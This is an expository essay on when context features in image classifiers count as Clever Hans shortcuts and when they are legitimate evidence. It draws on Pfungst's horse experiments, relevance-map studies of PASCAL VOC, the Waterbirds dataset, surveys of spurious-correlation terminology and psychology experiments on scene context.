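# When context features count as Clever Hans shortcuts and when they are legitimate evidence

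## The horse tag and the water behind boats

An image classifier is a program that assigns labels such as "horse" or "boat" to photographs. A learning algorithm adjusts the classifier using thousands of labelled pictures until its answers match the labels as often as possible. Anything that tends to occur with a label can improve the match, and much of it lies outside the object, such as the water around a boat, the rails under a train, or a photographer's name in the corner. These are context features, which include anything in the input other than the thing the classifier should recognise.

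Someone who sees a grey shape on a lake at dusk and takes it for a boat is using the lake as evidence, and most people would call that sensible. A classifier that identifies horses by a photographer's tag seems closer to cheating. The tag is an artifact, a context feature that is in the data because of how people made or collected it. Researchers call a model a Clever Hans predictor when it gives right answers on test data for a reason its makers regard as wrong.

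It is hard to say what makes a classifier's reason wrong. It might be wrong because the makers intended a different task, because the feature is poor evidence, because the feature will be missing where people use the classifier, or because it has no suitable causal tie to the label. These explanations usually lead to the same conclusion about the tag, but not about the water.

### What Hans could see

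The name "Clever Hans" comes from a horse that Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher, exhibited in Germany in the early 1900s. Hans seemed to add, read, spell and keep track of the calendar, and he gave his answers by tapping a hoof. In 1904, a commission of thirteen people, including a veterinarian and a circus manager, looked for tricks and found none. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes the experiments that explained the performance in his 1907 book, *Clever Hans*.

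Pfungst's main method was to alternate trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present did, so that the horse's tiredness or sulking could not explain the difference in results. When the questioner had seen the number on a card, Hans tapped it correctly in 98% of 42 tests. When nobody had seen it, he was correct in 8% of 49. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could know the sum. He got 3 of 31 right, compared with 29 of 31 on the same kind of problem when the questioners knew the answer.

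The horse was evidently getting a signal from the people, and tests with large blinders showed that he got it by sight. He answered correctly in 89% of the 56 tests in which he saw the questioner, and in 6% of the 35 in which he certainly did not. The signal was a movement that the questioners made without knowing it. After asking a question, they leaned forward a little to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, their heads jerked up slightly, and he stopped. Pfungst tested this by making the movement on purpose. He told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent forward until he had counted 20, and Hans tapped 20 times. He asked for 3 plus 4 but did not move until the count reached 14, and Hans tapped 14 times. Twenty-six tests of this kind gave the same result.

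The cue existed only when somebody present knew the answer. Hans was asked 14 questions about the weekday on which a date fell and answered four correctly. His keeper was standing by and happened to know those four. When the dates were more remote and the keeper could not work them out, Hans failed too. Hans had a real skill, but it was useless to anyone who wanted a sum worked out, because somebody had to work it out first. Von Osten could not have revealed this by giving more ordinary demonstrations, because the questioner always knew the answer.

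Machine learning has a close counterpart to that kind of demonstration. Developers usually test a classifier on pictures set aside from the same collection as the training pictures. If something in that collection gives the label away, it will appear in both the training and test pictures, and the test score will look excellent.

### Two classifiers and one benchmark

That had happened in PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs of twenty kinds of object that researchers used for years to compare classifiers. Samek and Müller (2019) note in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that an automatic crawl of the photo site Flickr gathered the pictures. Nobody seems to have gone through them all by eye. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) took two classifiers that did well on this benchmark and examined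 which parts of the pictures their answers depended on.

One was a Fisher vector classifier, a type in use before deep networks became dominant. It computes many small descriptions of local texture and edges, condenses them into one long list of numbers for the picture and its subregions, and applies a linear rule to that list. The other was a deep neural network that the researchers fine-tuned, or trained further, on PASCAL pictures after it had learned from ImageNet, a much larger and more varied collection. The scores below are average precision in per cent, which measures how consistently a classifier ranks pictures that contain an object above those that do not.

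| Class | Fisher vector classifier | Fine-tuned network |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.45 | 81.60 |
| Boat | 70.88 | 77.20 |
| Aeroplane | 79.08 | 88.08 |
| Sheep | 49.58 | 74.04 |
| Mean of all twenty classes | 59.99 | 72.12 |

Someone choosing between the two from these numbers alone would have had no reason to prefer the network for finding horses.

To see what lay behind the scores the researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). The method takes the score that a model gave to a class and passes it back through the model, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. At each step a unit *j* holds some amount of relevance *R<sub>j</sub>* and divides it among the units *i* that fed into it, in proportion to *z<sub>ij</sub>*, the contribution that unit *i* made to the activation of unit *j*:

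$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{k} z_{kj}}\, R_j$$

In the basic scheme, the values of all pixels add up to the original score. Drawn as a picture, these values form a relevance map, in which positive values mark pixels that counted for the class and negative values mark pixels that counted against it. The maps for the Fisher vector classifier are coarse, because each local description covers a patch of the image and the method spreads its relevance evenly over that patch. A relevance map is a good way to find out where to look, but what it can prove is a separate question.

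On a typical horse picture, the network's relevance map highlighted the horse and its rider. The Fisher vector classifier's map showed almost nothing there and instead highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a small source tag with a copyright notice. The benchmark had been in use for most of a decade, and about a fifth of its horse images carried such a tag. The tagged images came from the same horse-themed online collection.

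Lapuschkin and colleagues followed up the maps by editing pictures. When they cut the tag out of a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a sports car on a green meadow, the classifier's answer changed to "horse". This test resembles holding still until Hans has tapped 20, because in both cases the experimenters supplied the cue without the thing it was supposed to stand for and got the answer that went with the cue. Results from single edited pictures could be flukes, but a comparison across the test images supports them. The Fisher vector classifier found a much larger share of the tagged horses than of the untagged ones, while the network did about equally well on both.

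For boats, by contrast, the Fisher vector classifier's relevance was on the water, mostly in the lower part of the frame, and the boats themselves often counted against the label "boat". Hulls below the horizon and a person standing in front of the water received negative values because they covered it up. When the researchers entered a photograph of a shipwreck on land, the outline of the wreck still supported the label "boat" in the network, but the Fisher vector classifier had strong evidence against that label and classified the photograph as "aeroplane".

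Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) had reported both the tag and the water four years earlier in *Analyzing Classifiers*, and had predicted that the classifier's accuracy would fall drastically on boats out of the water. That is very plausible, but one wreck is not enough to measure the drop. Measuring it would require a shifted test, meaning a test on data that differ from the training data in a chosen respect, with enough boats on land to yield a score.

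The 2015 paper also introduced a number for how much a classifier depends on context. PASCAL supplies a box around each object, so one can divide the average relevance of the pixels outside the box by the average inside it:

$$\mu = \frac{\frac{1}{|P_{\text{out}}|}\sum_{q \in P_{\text{out}}} R_q}{\frac{1}{|P_{\text{in}}|}\sum_{p \in P_{\text{in}}} R_p}$$

*P*<sub>out</sub> and *P*<sub>in</sub> are the sets of pixels outside and inside the box, and the 2019 version counts only pixels with positive relevance. A ratio of 1 means that a pixel outside the box matters as much on average as a pixel inside it. The Fisher vector classifier had its highest ratios for boats and aeroplanes, where it used water and sky. It used little context for bicycles, cars and motorbikes. Bach and colleagues reasonably explain that all three appear in streets, so the street does not help to tell them apart. The network's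 ratios were mostly much lower, with exceptions among chairs, sofas and dining tables, which often appear together in living rooms.

The ratio helps find classes worth inspecting, but it can't distinguish shortcuts from legitimate evidence, because a tag in the corner of an image and the water under a boat both lie outside the bounding box and are counted the same way. The boxes are also crude, since a box around a climbing aircraft includes a lot of sky.

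### Four ways to recognise a horse

Going through relevance maps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues automated part of the work. They shrank the maps to a small common size, linked each map to the maps most similar to it, and used a clustering algorithm to find groups within the resulting network of links. A person then only has to inspect a few examples from each group. For the Fisher vector classifier and the class "horse" they found four groups, which they read as four strategies:

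- detecting a horse and its rider;
- detecting the source tag in pictures in portrait format;
- detecting wooden hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding;
- detecting the source tag in pictures in landscape format.

Although nobody defends the tag, Lapuschkin and colleagues concede that connecting it with horses is "completely valid" within the world of this dataset. Nothing in the pictures indicates that the connection is a bad one, so an algorithm that learns only from them makes no mistake in using it. Objecting to the connection requires knowledge from outside the data, about what horses are or what the classifier is for.

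The hurdles are harder to classify. Horses really do jump over hurdles, so the link between them is not a by-product of somebody's copyright practice. Athletics tracks have hurdles too, but no horses. The benchmark also exaggerates the link, because a large part of its remaining horse pictures came from show-jumping events. Photographs of horses on farms would contain far fewer hurdles. The feature's strength therefore comes partly from the world and partly from how the pictures were collected, so a definition that sorts features into artifacts and natural context has to put this one partly in each category.

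Using the rider to recognize a horse seems legitimate, even though the rider is not part of the horse. A classifier that gives weight to the rider uses context just as one that gives weight to the hurdle does, and horses in a paddock have neither. The network, which serves in the comparison as the model that gets things right, also had relevance on riders, and in some jumping pictures on the riders' knees. The researchers don't object to this, which seems reasonable, but it means that being outside the object cannot be the only thing wrong with the tag.

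A classifier can do better on horse images with hurdles than on those without, even if it doesn't use the hurdles. Both classifiers did better on the images with hurdles, but according to the relevance maps, only the Fisher vector classifier used them. The network's relevance was on horses in mid-jump, which photographers tend to shoot from the front, and such pictures happen to contain hurdles.

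The newer type of model had the problem too. The clustering revealed a strategy of the network's own, for aeroplanes, which earlier inspection of the maps by hand had missed. The network accepts only square inputs, so the researchers had filled out oblong photographs by repeating the pixels along the edges, a routine step in computer vision. The sky behind an aeroplane is often clear, so the added strips were plain blue bands, and in one group of aeroplane pictures the network's relevance lay on those bands.

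Changing the filling of the strips confirmed the suspicion. Random noise lowered the score for "aeroplane" the most, and uniform sky blue lowered it much less than random colours did. In pictures without an aeroplane, plain strips of a fitting colour raised the score. The outside-inside ratio had not revealed this because, for this class, the network relied mostly on the aircraft and only weakly on context.

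The blue bands are clearly an artifact, because engineers added them and no camera recorded them. But they copy the sky, which is context for aeroplanes in much the same way that water is context for boats.

### Three labels for one worry

The vocabulary for such cases was loose from the start. Bach and colleagues discuss the water under the heading "Contextual features" and the tag under "Artefactual features", and introduce both as possible examples of undesirable features. A few pages earlier, they look at the same classifier's maps for trains and dining tables and treat rails and tableware as sensible evidence. They do not explain why water under a boat might be undesirable when rails under a train are not.

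The main text of the 2019 paper calls the classifier's reliance on the horse tag "a clear case of 'Clever Hans' behavior" and does not mention the water. The supplement discusses the water at length, calls it a "contextual bias", and adds that a classifier of this kind will most likely fail outside the benchmark. Samek and Müller, who co-wrote both earlier papers, do not make this distinction. They list boats recognised by water, trains recognised by rails and horses recognised by the copyright tag as examples of models that are right for the wrong reason. The rails were treated as good evidence in 2015 and as a Clever Hans cue by 2019, although the finding about the classifier had not changed.

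Samek and Müller justify the harsher verdict by saying that such models will fail in the real world, where a sailing boat may lie on a trailer and horses do not have a copyright sign on them. They mention no such failure for trains, and one would be harder to find, because a train off its rails is a much rarer sight than a boat on a trailer. If the prospect of failure makes a cue illegitimate, the three cases on their list differ considerably in how illegitimate they are.

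Part of the confusion comes from using "shortcut", "spurious correlation" and "confounder" interchangeably. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, observes that researchers mostly use these terms informally for the same underlying problem, and it proposes definitions that distinguish them.

On this proposal, a spurious correlation is a link in the data between the label and an input feature that is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way. The correlation is world-induced if it exists in the world itself, as with waterbirds and water. It is sampling-induced if the data collection created it, as when all the waterbird pictures in a set bear a photographer's signature and the others do not. Other authors call correlations spurious on other grounds, but they also use the term for a property of the data, which is there whether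 or not any model uses it.

For testing purposes, a shortcut is a decision rule a model uses that does well on data like the training data but fails on data where the intended rule would still work. "If there is a tag in the corner, answer horse" is such a rule. "Clever Hans" describes a model that passes its tests by following one. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* treats Clever Hans behaviour as fitting its definition of a shortcut, and the two labels usually apply together. They can still differ in emphasis, since "shortcut" stresses that the rule fails on other data, while "Clever Hans" stresses that the model relies on a reason its makers would reject.

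Tags and horses were correlated in the test images, whichever classifier was used, but only the Fisher vector classifier had a rule that exploited the correlation. When Lapuschkin and colleagues call that classifier a Clever Hans case, they add a judgement that almost everyone shares. One can move from correlation to rule to the same judgement for the boats, but only after deciding that water is irrelevant to the task as intended, and the photographs do not settle that.

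## The view that the intended task decides

On one common view, a feature is valid if it is relevant to the task as the classifier's builders intended it, and relying on any other feature is a shortcut, however well it predicts the label. The photographer's tag is then clearly a shortcut, because nobody who asks for a horse detector wants a detector of copyright notices. The same test can decide whether water is a valid feature for recognising boats, provided that somebody can say what "recognise boats" meant.

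### Relevant features and all the others

The most detailed version of this view is the definition in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*. It starts with a picture's features, which can be as small as one pixel or as abstract as the colour of a bird's wing. Pictures in the world follow a "ground truth" distribution, *P*<sub>gt</sub>, which nobody can sample directly. A dataset comes from a distorted distribution, *P*, which depends on where photographers went, what they uploaded and how the pictures were collected.

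A task *T* leads from a set of input features to a set of target features, with no overlap between the two:

$$T: F_{\text{input}} \to F_{\text{target}}$$

For a bird classifier, the inputs are the pixels and whatever they depict, and the target is the label, say "landbird" or "waterbird". A function *c* measures how strongly two features go together in the dataset, on a scale from 0 to 1. Somebody then has to pick out the input features that are relevant to solving the task in the intended way. Every correlation between the target and one of the other input features is spurious:

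$$c(f_i, f_j)\ \text{is spurious if}\ f_i \in F_{\text{input}} \setminus F_{\text{relevant}}\ \text{and}\ f_j \in F_{\text{target}}$$

Anyone with the dataset can compute *c*, but the makers must specify *F*<sub>relevant</sub>, because it can't be computed from the pictures. Whether a feature counts as a shortcut or as legitimate evidence depends on that set.

In these terms, a world-induced correlation is already present in *P*<sub>gt</sub>, while a sampling-induced one appears only in *P*. Both allow shortcuts. If the task is to recognise an object by its own appearance, a boat classifier that relies on water and a horse classifier that relies on a tag have the same fault. The origin still matters in practice because a world-induced correlation will probably recur in the next dataset and a sampling-induced one probably won't.

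On this view, the strength of the correlation does not affect the verdict either, though surveys disagree on this point. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, define a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the label, and give the example of an attribute that occurs with two different labels. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* objects that a spurious correlation can be perfect. If every horse picture in a collection had a tag and no other picture did, the tag would identify horses without error but would still have nothing to do with them. Anyone who thinks that the task decides must agree with this objection, and must also accept the strong claim that no record of predictive success can make an irrelevant feature valid.

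A change of task can turn a context feature from a shortcut into legitimate evidence. Suppose the developers want to sort the same bird photographs by habitat. The background is then the relevant feature, and plumage, which usually correlates with habitat, becomes the spurious one. Many people find this the most attractive part of the view, because it explains why the same water in the background can be a shortcut in one project and good evidence in another.

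### A landbird in front of water

The bird example comes from a dataset called Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built to study this problem. They cut birds out of an existing collection of photographs and pasted them onto new scenes, either ocean and lakes or bamboo and broadleaf forest. In the training set they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. *Mind the GAP* (2024), a later paper that uses the dataset, lists the resulting numbers of training pictures:

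| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

A rule that uses only the background classifies 4,555 of these 4,795 pictures correctly (95%). In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so the same rule gets 50% right, and it gets every picture wrong in the two groups where bird and background don't match.

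Sagawa and colleagues trained a network in the ordinary way, and it reached an average accuracy of 97.3%, with groups weighted as in the training set, but only 60.0% in its worst group. It had learned something about birds but still did badly on the unusual combinations. When they stopped training after one pass over the pictures, average accuracy was 93.8% and worst-group accuracy was 6.7%, very close to what the background rule would produce on its own.

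These figures count as failures because of how the dataset assigns its labels. It labels a bird a waterbird if the species is on a list that includes albatrosses, gulls, puffins, mallards and loons, and a landbird otherwise. The researchers fixed the label before they chose the scene, so the scene could never change the right answer. The background is irrelevant because they chose to build the data that way.

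"Waterbird" refers to habitat, and a species is on the list because it lives on the sea or on lakes. The makers wanted to know from the bird's appearance where its species belongs, regardless of where this particular bird was. By their rule, a kingfisher would be a landbird, even though it eats fish. This is a coherent task, but nobody could work it out from the word "waterbird" alone.

The best argument for counting only the object starts from a remark in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* that a water background does not turn a landbird into a waterbird. The label refers only to the bird, so the right answer can change if the bird changes but not if only the scene does. The same holds for boats, since a boat on a trailer is still a boat and a harbour scene should not be labelled "boat" once every boat has left. A classifier that needs water before it will answer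 "boat" has learned where people photograph boats rather than what a boat is.

This argument convincingly shows that water is no part of being a boat, but not that water is useless for judging whether a grey shape is a boat. Makers might reasonably want a model that has learned what boats are, or one that gets as many labels right as it can. If they want the second, water is relevant to the task as intended. The rule that only the object counts therefore applies to a classifier only if its makers intended it. The argument is also much stronger against a model that *needs* water than against one that uses water when the hull is blurred and manages without it when the hull is clear.

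### Expectation, expertise and 287 papers

In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) developed methods for making trained networks ignore unwanted features, so they needed a way to identify those features. They admit that deciding whether a feature is Clever Hans or benign often depends on how one expects the model to behave and on expert knowledge of the field. They call the features a model ought to use "valid", by which they mean "intended or expected".

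A feature can be unexpected without being unintended. Suppose a team trains a network to detect skin cancer from photographs, and the network relies on a faint texture around the lesion that no dermatologist has ever described. The texture is unexpected, but whether it is unintended depends on whether the team wanted a network that follows textbook criteria or one that finds cancers. If every unexpected feature counted as a Clever Hans shortcut, every discovery would count as one at first.

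Expert knowledge is a better guide than expectation, because an expert can find out where a feature comes from. Zech and colleagues reported in 2018 that a network for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays had learned to detect the metal token that technicians place at the edge of the image. Hospitals place the token slightly differently, so it helped the network estimate how common pneumonia was among the patients. A computer scientist might not recognize the bright patch in the corner as a metal token placed by a technician, but a radiologist would.

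Even so, experts who agree about the token may disagree about what is wrong with using it. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2026) offer four possible objections. The token might be irrelevant to the task, useless at a new hospital, something no doctor would go by, or dangerous to patients. They then survey the research literature to see which of these objections people raise.

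Their search for "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" and "shortcut" returned 713 papers. They read a random 200, kept the 49 that were relevant and added 16 frequently cited works from the bibliographies. From these 65 papers they derived four grounds, which they call frames. They then screened the other 513 search results and applied the same frames to the 222 papers that passed. The final sample was 287 papers, many of which gave more than one ground.

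| Ground for calling a correlation spurious | Papers | Share of the 287 |
|---|---|---|
| It does not hold on new data (generalizability) | 126 | 44% |
| It is irrelevant to the task (relevance) | 104 | 36% |
| Using it does harm (harmfulness) | 80 | 28% |
| A person would not use it (human-likeness) | 53 | 18% |
| It is not causal | 12 | 4% |

The counts are rough because readers had to judge what sentences in introductions meant. They still show that relevance is a common reason for calling something spurious, but not the usual one. The textbook statistical meaning of "spurious", a correlation without causation, hardly appears.

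Researchers also tend to conflate relevance and generalizability as grounds for calling a feature spurious. Ye and colleagues call backgrounds, textures and secondary objects "non-essential", which concerns relevance. In the next sentence they explain that people call such features spurious because they tend to change when the data change, which concerns generalizability. Both may be true of the water around a boat. But rails are not part of a train and are rarely missing when there is one, so they count as spurious on grounds of relevance but not of generalizability.

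The word "relevant" has no fixed technical meaning. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) says that the field still lacks a unified definition of shortcut features, and it defines a feature as task-relevant if it takes exactly as many distinct values as there are classes. By that test, a background that is always either land or water is relevant to classifying two kinds of bird. Sagawa and colleagues built their dataset on the assumption that the background is irrelevant to that task. Neither usage is a mistake, but only the one Sagawa and colleagues adopt helps a model's maker identify which features to worry about.

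### The angler and the tench

Bell and Wang object that what researchers call relevant often reflects the format of a benchmark. They discuss an ImageNet picture, labeled "tench", of somebody holding up that freshwater fish. Each picture gets one label, and ImageNet's usual list of a thousand classes includes "scuba diver" and "sturgeon" but neither "angler" nor "person". So only the fish counts as relevant, and the person holding it is treated as background despite filling much of the picture.

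The person who took the photograph would surely have described it differently. If the list had included "angler" and this picture had been given that label, the proud pose would have counted as evidence and the fish as context. Bell and Wang conclude that the judgement about what is context comes from the available labels and researchers' ideas about the application, not from the image itself. They find the same habit in work by Singla and Feizi, who noticed that flowers often appear in ImageNet's pictures of insects and classed the flowers as spurious because they are not part of the insect, even though insects do visit flowers. Allowing only one label per picture makes everything else in it seem irrelevant.

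Someone who thinks that the intended task decides what is relevant can accept nearly all of this. A list of permitted answers is part of a task, so adding "angler" to the list changes the task, just as asking about habitat did. The view implies that relevance changes with the task, so these cases don't count against it. But someone who holds it has to give up the rule of thumb that foregrounds are relevant and backgrounds are not. Researchers often apply that rule as if it were a fact about photographs, when it has to be justified separately for each task.

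This view is hard to apply to benchmarks. Their makers collect them to compare classifiers, and on the narrowest reading the task is only to output the recorded label. On that reading, the angler's grip is as legitimate a piece of evidence as the fish, and so is a copyright notice. To exclude them, we have to know what else the makers intended the benchmark to test.

### Intentions that nobody wrote down

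Usually nobody has written down the intended task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* acknowledges that the tasks people set for models are "generally not precisely defined". For example, a model learning to separate waterbirds from landbirds receives labeled pictures but no definition of either category. In Bell and Wang's account, the developer has a loose idea of a true function *f* that gives every picture its right label. But infinitely many functions fit any finite set of training pictures, and they differ on pictures outside the set. Stating *f* exactly enough to choose among them is practically impossible.

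If the makers never thought about boats on trailers, it is unclear that they had any intention about them. The researchers' change of mind about rails between 2015 and 2019 is what one would expect if there was no intention to begin with. There is also a danger of hindsight, since a team that calls a feature unintended only after it has made the model fail is judging by the failure rather than by any prior intention.

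One reply is that people can mean something definite without having thought of it. Someone who asks for a horse detector has probably never considered copyright notices, but would reject their use immediately on seeing the relevance map, and would be right to say that they never asked for this. Ordinary instructions often work this way. The reply works for the copyright notice because everyone reacts the same way. Sensible people react differently to a map that highlights the water, so it seems more honest to say that the makers' intention did not cover this case than to claim that it must have excluded the water all along.

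A more practical reply is to write the intention down, at least for the features that matter. Sagawa and colleagues do this with groups. The makers name an attribute on which the model should not depend, such as the background, and split the training pictures by attribute and label, which for the birds gives the four groups in the table above. Ordinary training minimises the average error over all pictures. Their method, group distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the error in whichever group is worst off:

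$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\left[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\right]$$

Here *θ* stands for the model's adjustable numbers, *P<sub>g</sub>* for the pictures in group *g*, and *ℓ* for the penalty on a wrong or uncertain answer. By listing the groups, the makers put in writing what they want the model not to use. When training stopped after one pass through the data, the method reached 86.0% accuracy on the worst group of birds and 93.2% on average.

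The statement can even be somewhat inaccurate. In a dataset of celebrity faces, the task was to tell blond hair from dark, and the unwanted attribute was gender. The researchers named lipstick as a stand-in for gender, along with four unrelated attributes. Accuracy in the worst group was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when they named gender itself and 37.8% with ordinary training. But somebody still had to suspect that gender was the problem, so nobody could have used such a list to catch the horse tag before knowing about it.

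Robots that follow instructions offer a cleaner case, because the person in charge states the task every time. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) concerns models that take camera images and a written instruction and produce a robot's movements. The paper defines the intended policy as one that chooses the action *A* from the instruction *T* and the visual information *U* needed to carry it out. In a shortcut policy, an irrelevant visual cue *Z* takes the place of the instruction:

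$$\pi_{\text{intended}}(A \mid U, T) \qquad \pi_{\text{shortcut}}(A \mid U, Z)$$

Suppose a red mat lay on the table whenever the training instruction was to pick up the cup. To test whether the robot relies on the mat, we can leave it there and ask for something else. The shortcut rate is the percentage of these mismatched trials in which the robot attempts the task paired with the cue in training. A robot that reaches for the cup when asked for the spoon has plainly done the wrong thing, and we can judge this without a theory of intention.

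Yet the researchers still had to decide which visual details belong to *U* and which to *Z*. The instruction specifies what the robot should do, but not which cues it may use. This matters little for a mat. But the makers of a boat classifier can state their goal just as clearly, "find the boats", without settling whether the classifier may use the water as evidence.

### Whether people can be the standard

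When the makers have left no instructions about a cue, researchers often ask what a person would do. In Bell and Wang's survey, 53 papers invoke this human-likeness ground. Bell and Wang quote Geirhos and colleagues, who wrote in 2020 that a rule relying on texture and ignoring shape misses the task of object recognition "as it is understood for human vision". Human practice seems a natural guide to what the task involves, because "boat" and "horse" are human words and the labels in most datasets record human judgements.

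This view gives little support to counting only the object itself as legitimate evidence, because people also use surroundings to recognise things. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) includes holding models to standards that people would not meet among the forms of bias against them. A classifier that is not allowed to use the water in an image is being held to such a standard.

Bell and Wang also point out that most psychological research has studied people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, and that some findings about visual perception change substantially when researchers repeat the work elsewhere. So it is not obvious which people the model should resemble. It is also unclear how close the resemblance has to be, since some researchers want a model to give the same answers as people and others want it to reach those answers in the same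 way. The stricter demand requires a more complete account of how people reach their answers than psychology has.

The human-likeness standard fails where the aim is to do better than people. A system built to outperform radiologists would not be confined to what radiologists already notice. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, gives an example involving birds. Many animals have an extra type of colour receptor and can see contrasts that are invisible to most people, and a bird's mating display may depend on a patch of plumage that looks plain and dark to us. A classifier with a suitable camera could use that patch. The human-likeness standard would exclude it because no person would use it, even though the patch is part of the bird and would count as evidence under a standard of relevance to the object.

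Buckner places a third category between signal and noise, so he doesn't treat every pattern that predicts well as real. This category contains useful patterns introduced by recording or processing, which he calls artifacts, in a wider sense than the one used so far. A lens flare, for example, can help someone work out where the sun was, although there was no flare in the scene. Whether something counts as an artifact in this sense still depends on purpose. The director J. J. Abrams wanted the hundreds of flares in his *Star Trek* film, so for his audience they are part of the picture. Someone measuring the brightness of the sky in the same frames would want to remove them.

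Philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf criticise the human standard more directly. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), they call it "mechanistic chauvinism" to assume that a model's solution must lack generality if it differs from the human one, even when the model does as well as people. Their example is addition. A model that has memorised a huge table of sums cannot add, because it fails on sums outside the table, but a model that has learned a general procedure can, even if no person would do it that way.

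They consider the reply that people are the only undisputed example of the abilities in question, so there is nothing else to measure by. They answer that human abilities are a sensible starting point but not a condition that every competent system has to meet. This is convincing for addition, because arithmetic fixes the right answer to every sum, including sums nobody has tried, and so gives "general" a clear meaning. It is less helpful for a classifier that recognizes boats. Whether the classifier's rule is general depends on which new pictures it ought to handle, and arithmetic doesn't settle that, so we have to go back to asking its makers.

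People can specify what a system should predict even when they cannot specify which cues it should use. A hospital can define the right answer as whatever a later biopsy shows, without saying how a system should reach it from the scan. But if the makers specify only the target, "relevant to the intended task" can hardly mean more than "helps to get the target right", and a context feature will count as relevant whenever it is good enough evidence of the target.

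## The view that context is evidence, with its measured gains and costs

Some people judge a context feature only by how much it changes the probability of the label, so they don't have to decide which features belong to the object or what the makers intended. A grey shape is more likely to be a boat if it is on water than if it is on a motorway, so a classifier that ignores the water loses useful information.

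### Why more information should help

Write *O* for what a picture shows of the object, *S* for the rest of the scene and *Y* for the right label. Imagine an ideal recogniser that knows all the probabilities and always picks the most probable label. Its expected accuracy with the scene is at least as high as its accuracy without it:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_y P(Y=y \mid O, S)\right] \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\left[\max_y P(Y=y \mid O)\right]$$

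This is because the recogniser could always ignore *S*. The scene adds nothing if the object alone determines the label, but it may add a lot if the object is a smudge that could be a boat, a whale or a rock.

The result holds only if the pictures come from the mix of objects and scenes that the probabilities describe and the recogniser weighs object and scene correctly. Real classifiers are not ideal and the mix can change, so we need experiments to measure how much context helps in practice.

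Scenes carry information about the objects in them. Oliva and Torralba (2007), in *The role of context in object recognition*, averaged hundreds of photographs after shifting and scaling each one so that a keyboard sat in the centre. A monitor and a table appeared in the average, although nobody had selected the pictures for them. The same procedure with fire hydrants produced a strip of ground. They argue that such regularities matter most when the object is small, partly hidden or camouflaged. Their example is a street scene containing two dark blobs, which people describe as a car and a pedestrian. The "pedestrian" is actually the car's blob turned by 90 degrees, but the mistake is reasonable because an upright shape of that size in a street is usually a person.

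A program can also use the scene to narrow its search for objects. Detection programs used to search every position in a picture at every size. Torralba showed in 2001 that the scene predicts which objects are likely, where they will be and how large, so a program can search fewer places. A program can summarise a scene as a whole without identifying anything in it, so it can classify a scene as a harbour without first recognising the boats. *Using the Forest* describes how to combine such a summary with an object detector.

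### What people gain from a scene

Psychologists usually study this by showing people a scene for a fraction of a second. In *Scene Perception*, Biederman, Mezzanotte and Rabinowitz (1982) gave people the name of an object, showed them a scene for 150 milliseconds and asked whether the object at a marked place was the one named. Sometimes the object broke a rule about how things normally relate to their surroundings, such as a fire hydrant that floated in the air, stood in a kitchen, sat on top of a mailbox or towered over a building. People were slower and less accurate with such objects than with the same objects shown normally, and accuracy generally fell further when an object broke several rules at once. Putting the hydrant in a kitchen hurt performance no more than putting it on a mailbox in a street. So people were using their knowledge of where things belong in a street as well as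 which things streets contain.

Some psychologists suspect that experiments like this measure guessing. Oliva and Torralba report Hollingworth and Henderson's proposal that people perceive an object independently of its scene, and that the scene only biases their answers. This dispute matters more for theories of vision than for whether context is evidence, because someone who can't make out an object and guesses "tractor" because the scene is a farm is still using the farm as evidence. The guess will be right more often than a random one, as long as tractors appear on farms about as often in the experiment as they do in real life.

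Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman (2019), in *Putting visual object recognition in context*, measured how the benefit of context depends on the size of the object. They ran ten experiments with 80 people each, using 2,259 photographs containing 55 kinds of everyday object. In the basic experiment, a box marked where the object would be, the picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, and people then typed one word for the object. Some pictures were complete, and others showed only what was inside a tight rectangle around the object.

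People shown only the rectangle named 14% of the smallest objects and 67% of the largest. Showing them the complete picture multiplied their accuracy by 4.7 for the smallest objects, to about 66%, and by 1.1 for the largest. The smallest objects were therefore about as recognisable with their surroundings as the largest were without them. The scoring may favour context a little, because an answer counted as correct if it matched one from other people who had viewed the complete picture without a time limit. However, anyone who labels such small objects for a dataset also sees the whole photograph.

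Further experiments changed the surroundings and left the object alone. Moderately blurring the surroundings did not lower accuracy, nor did cutting them into four pieces and shuffling them, but shuffling 16 or 64 pieces did. Replacing the scene with a texture that had similar low-level statistics made people do slightly worse than with no surroundings at all. *The role of contextual materials in object recognition* (Lauer, Schmidt and Võ, 2021) similarly found that a fitting scene, such as a bathroom for a perfume bottle, helped people name an object, while a close-up of a fitting material, such as tiles, helped only marginally. People evidently benefited from the layout and meaning of a scene. The Fisher vector classifier that found boats by their water used scenes more crudely, relying largely on local texture.

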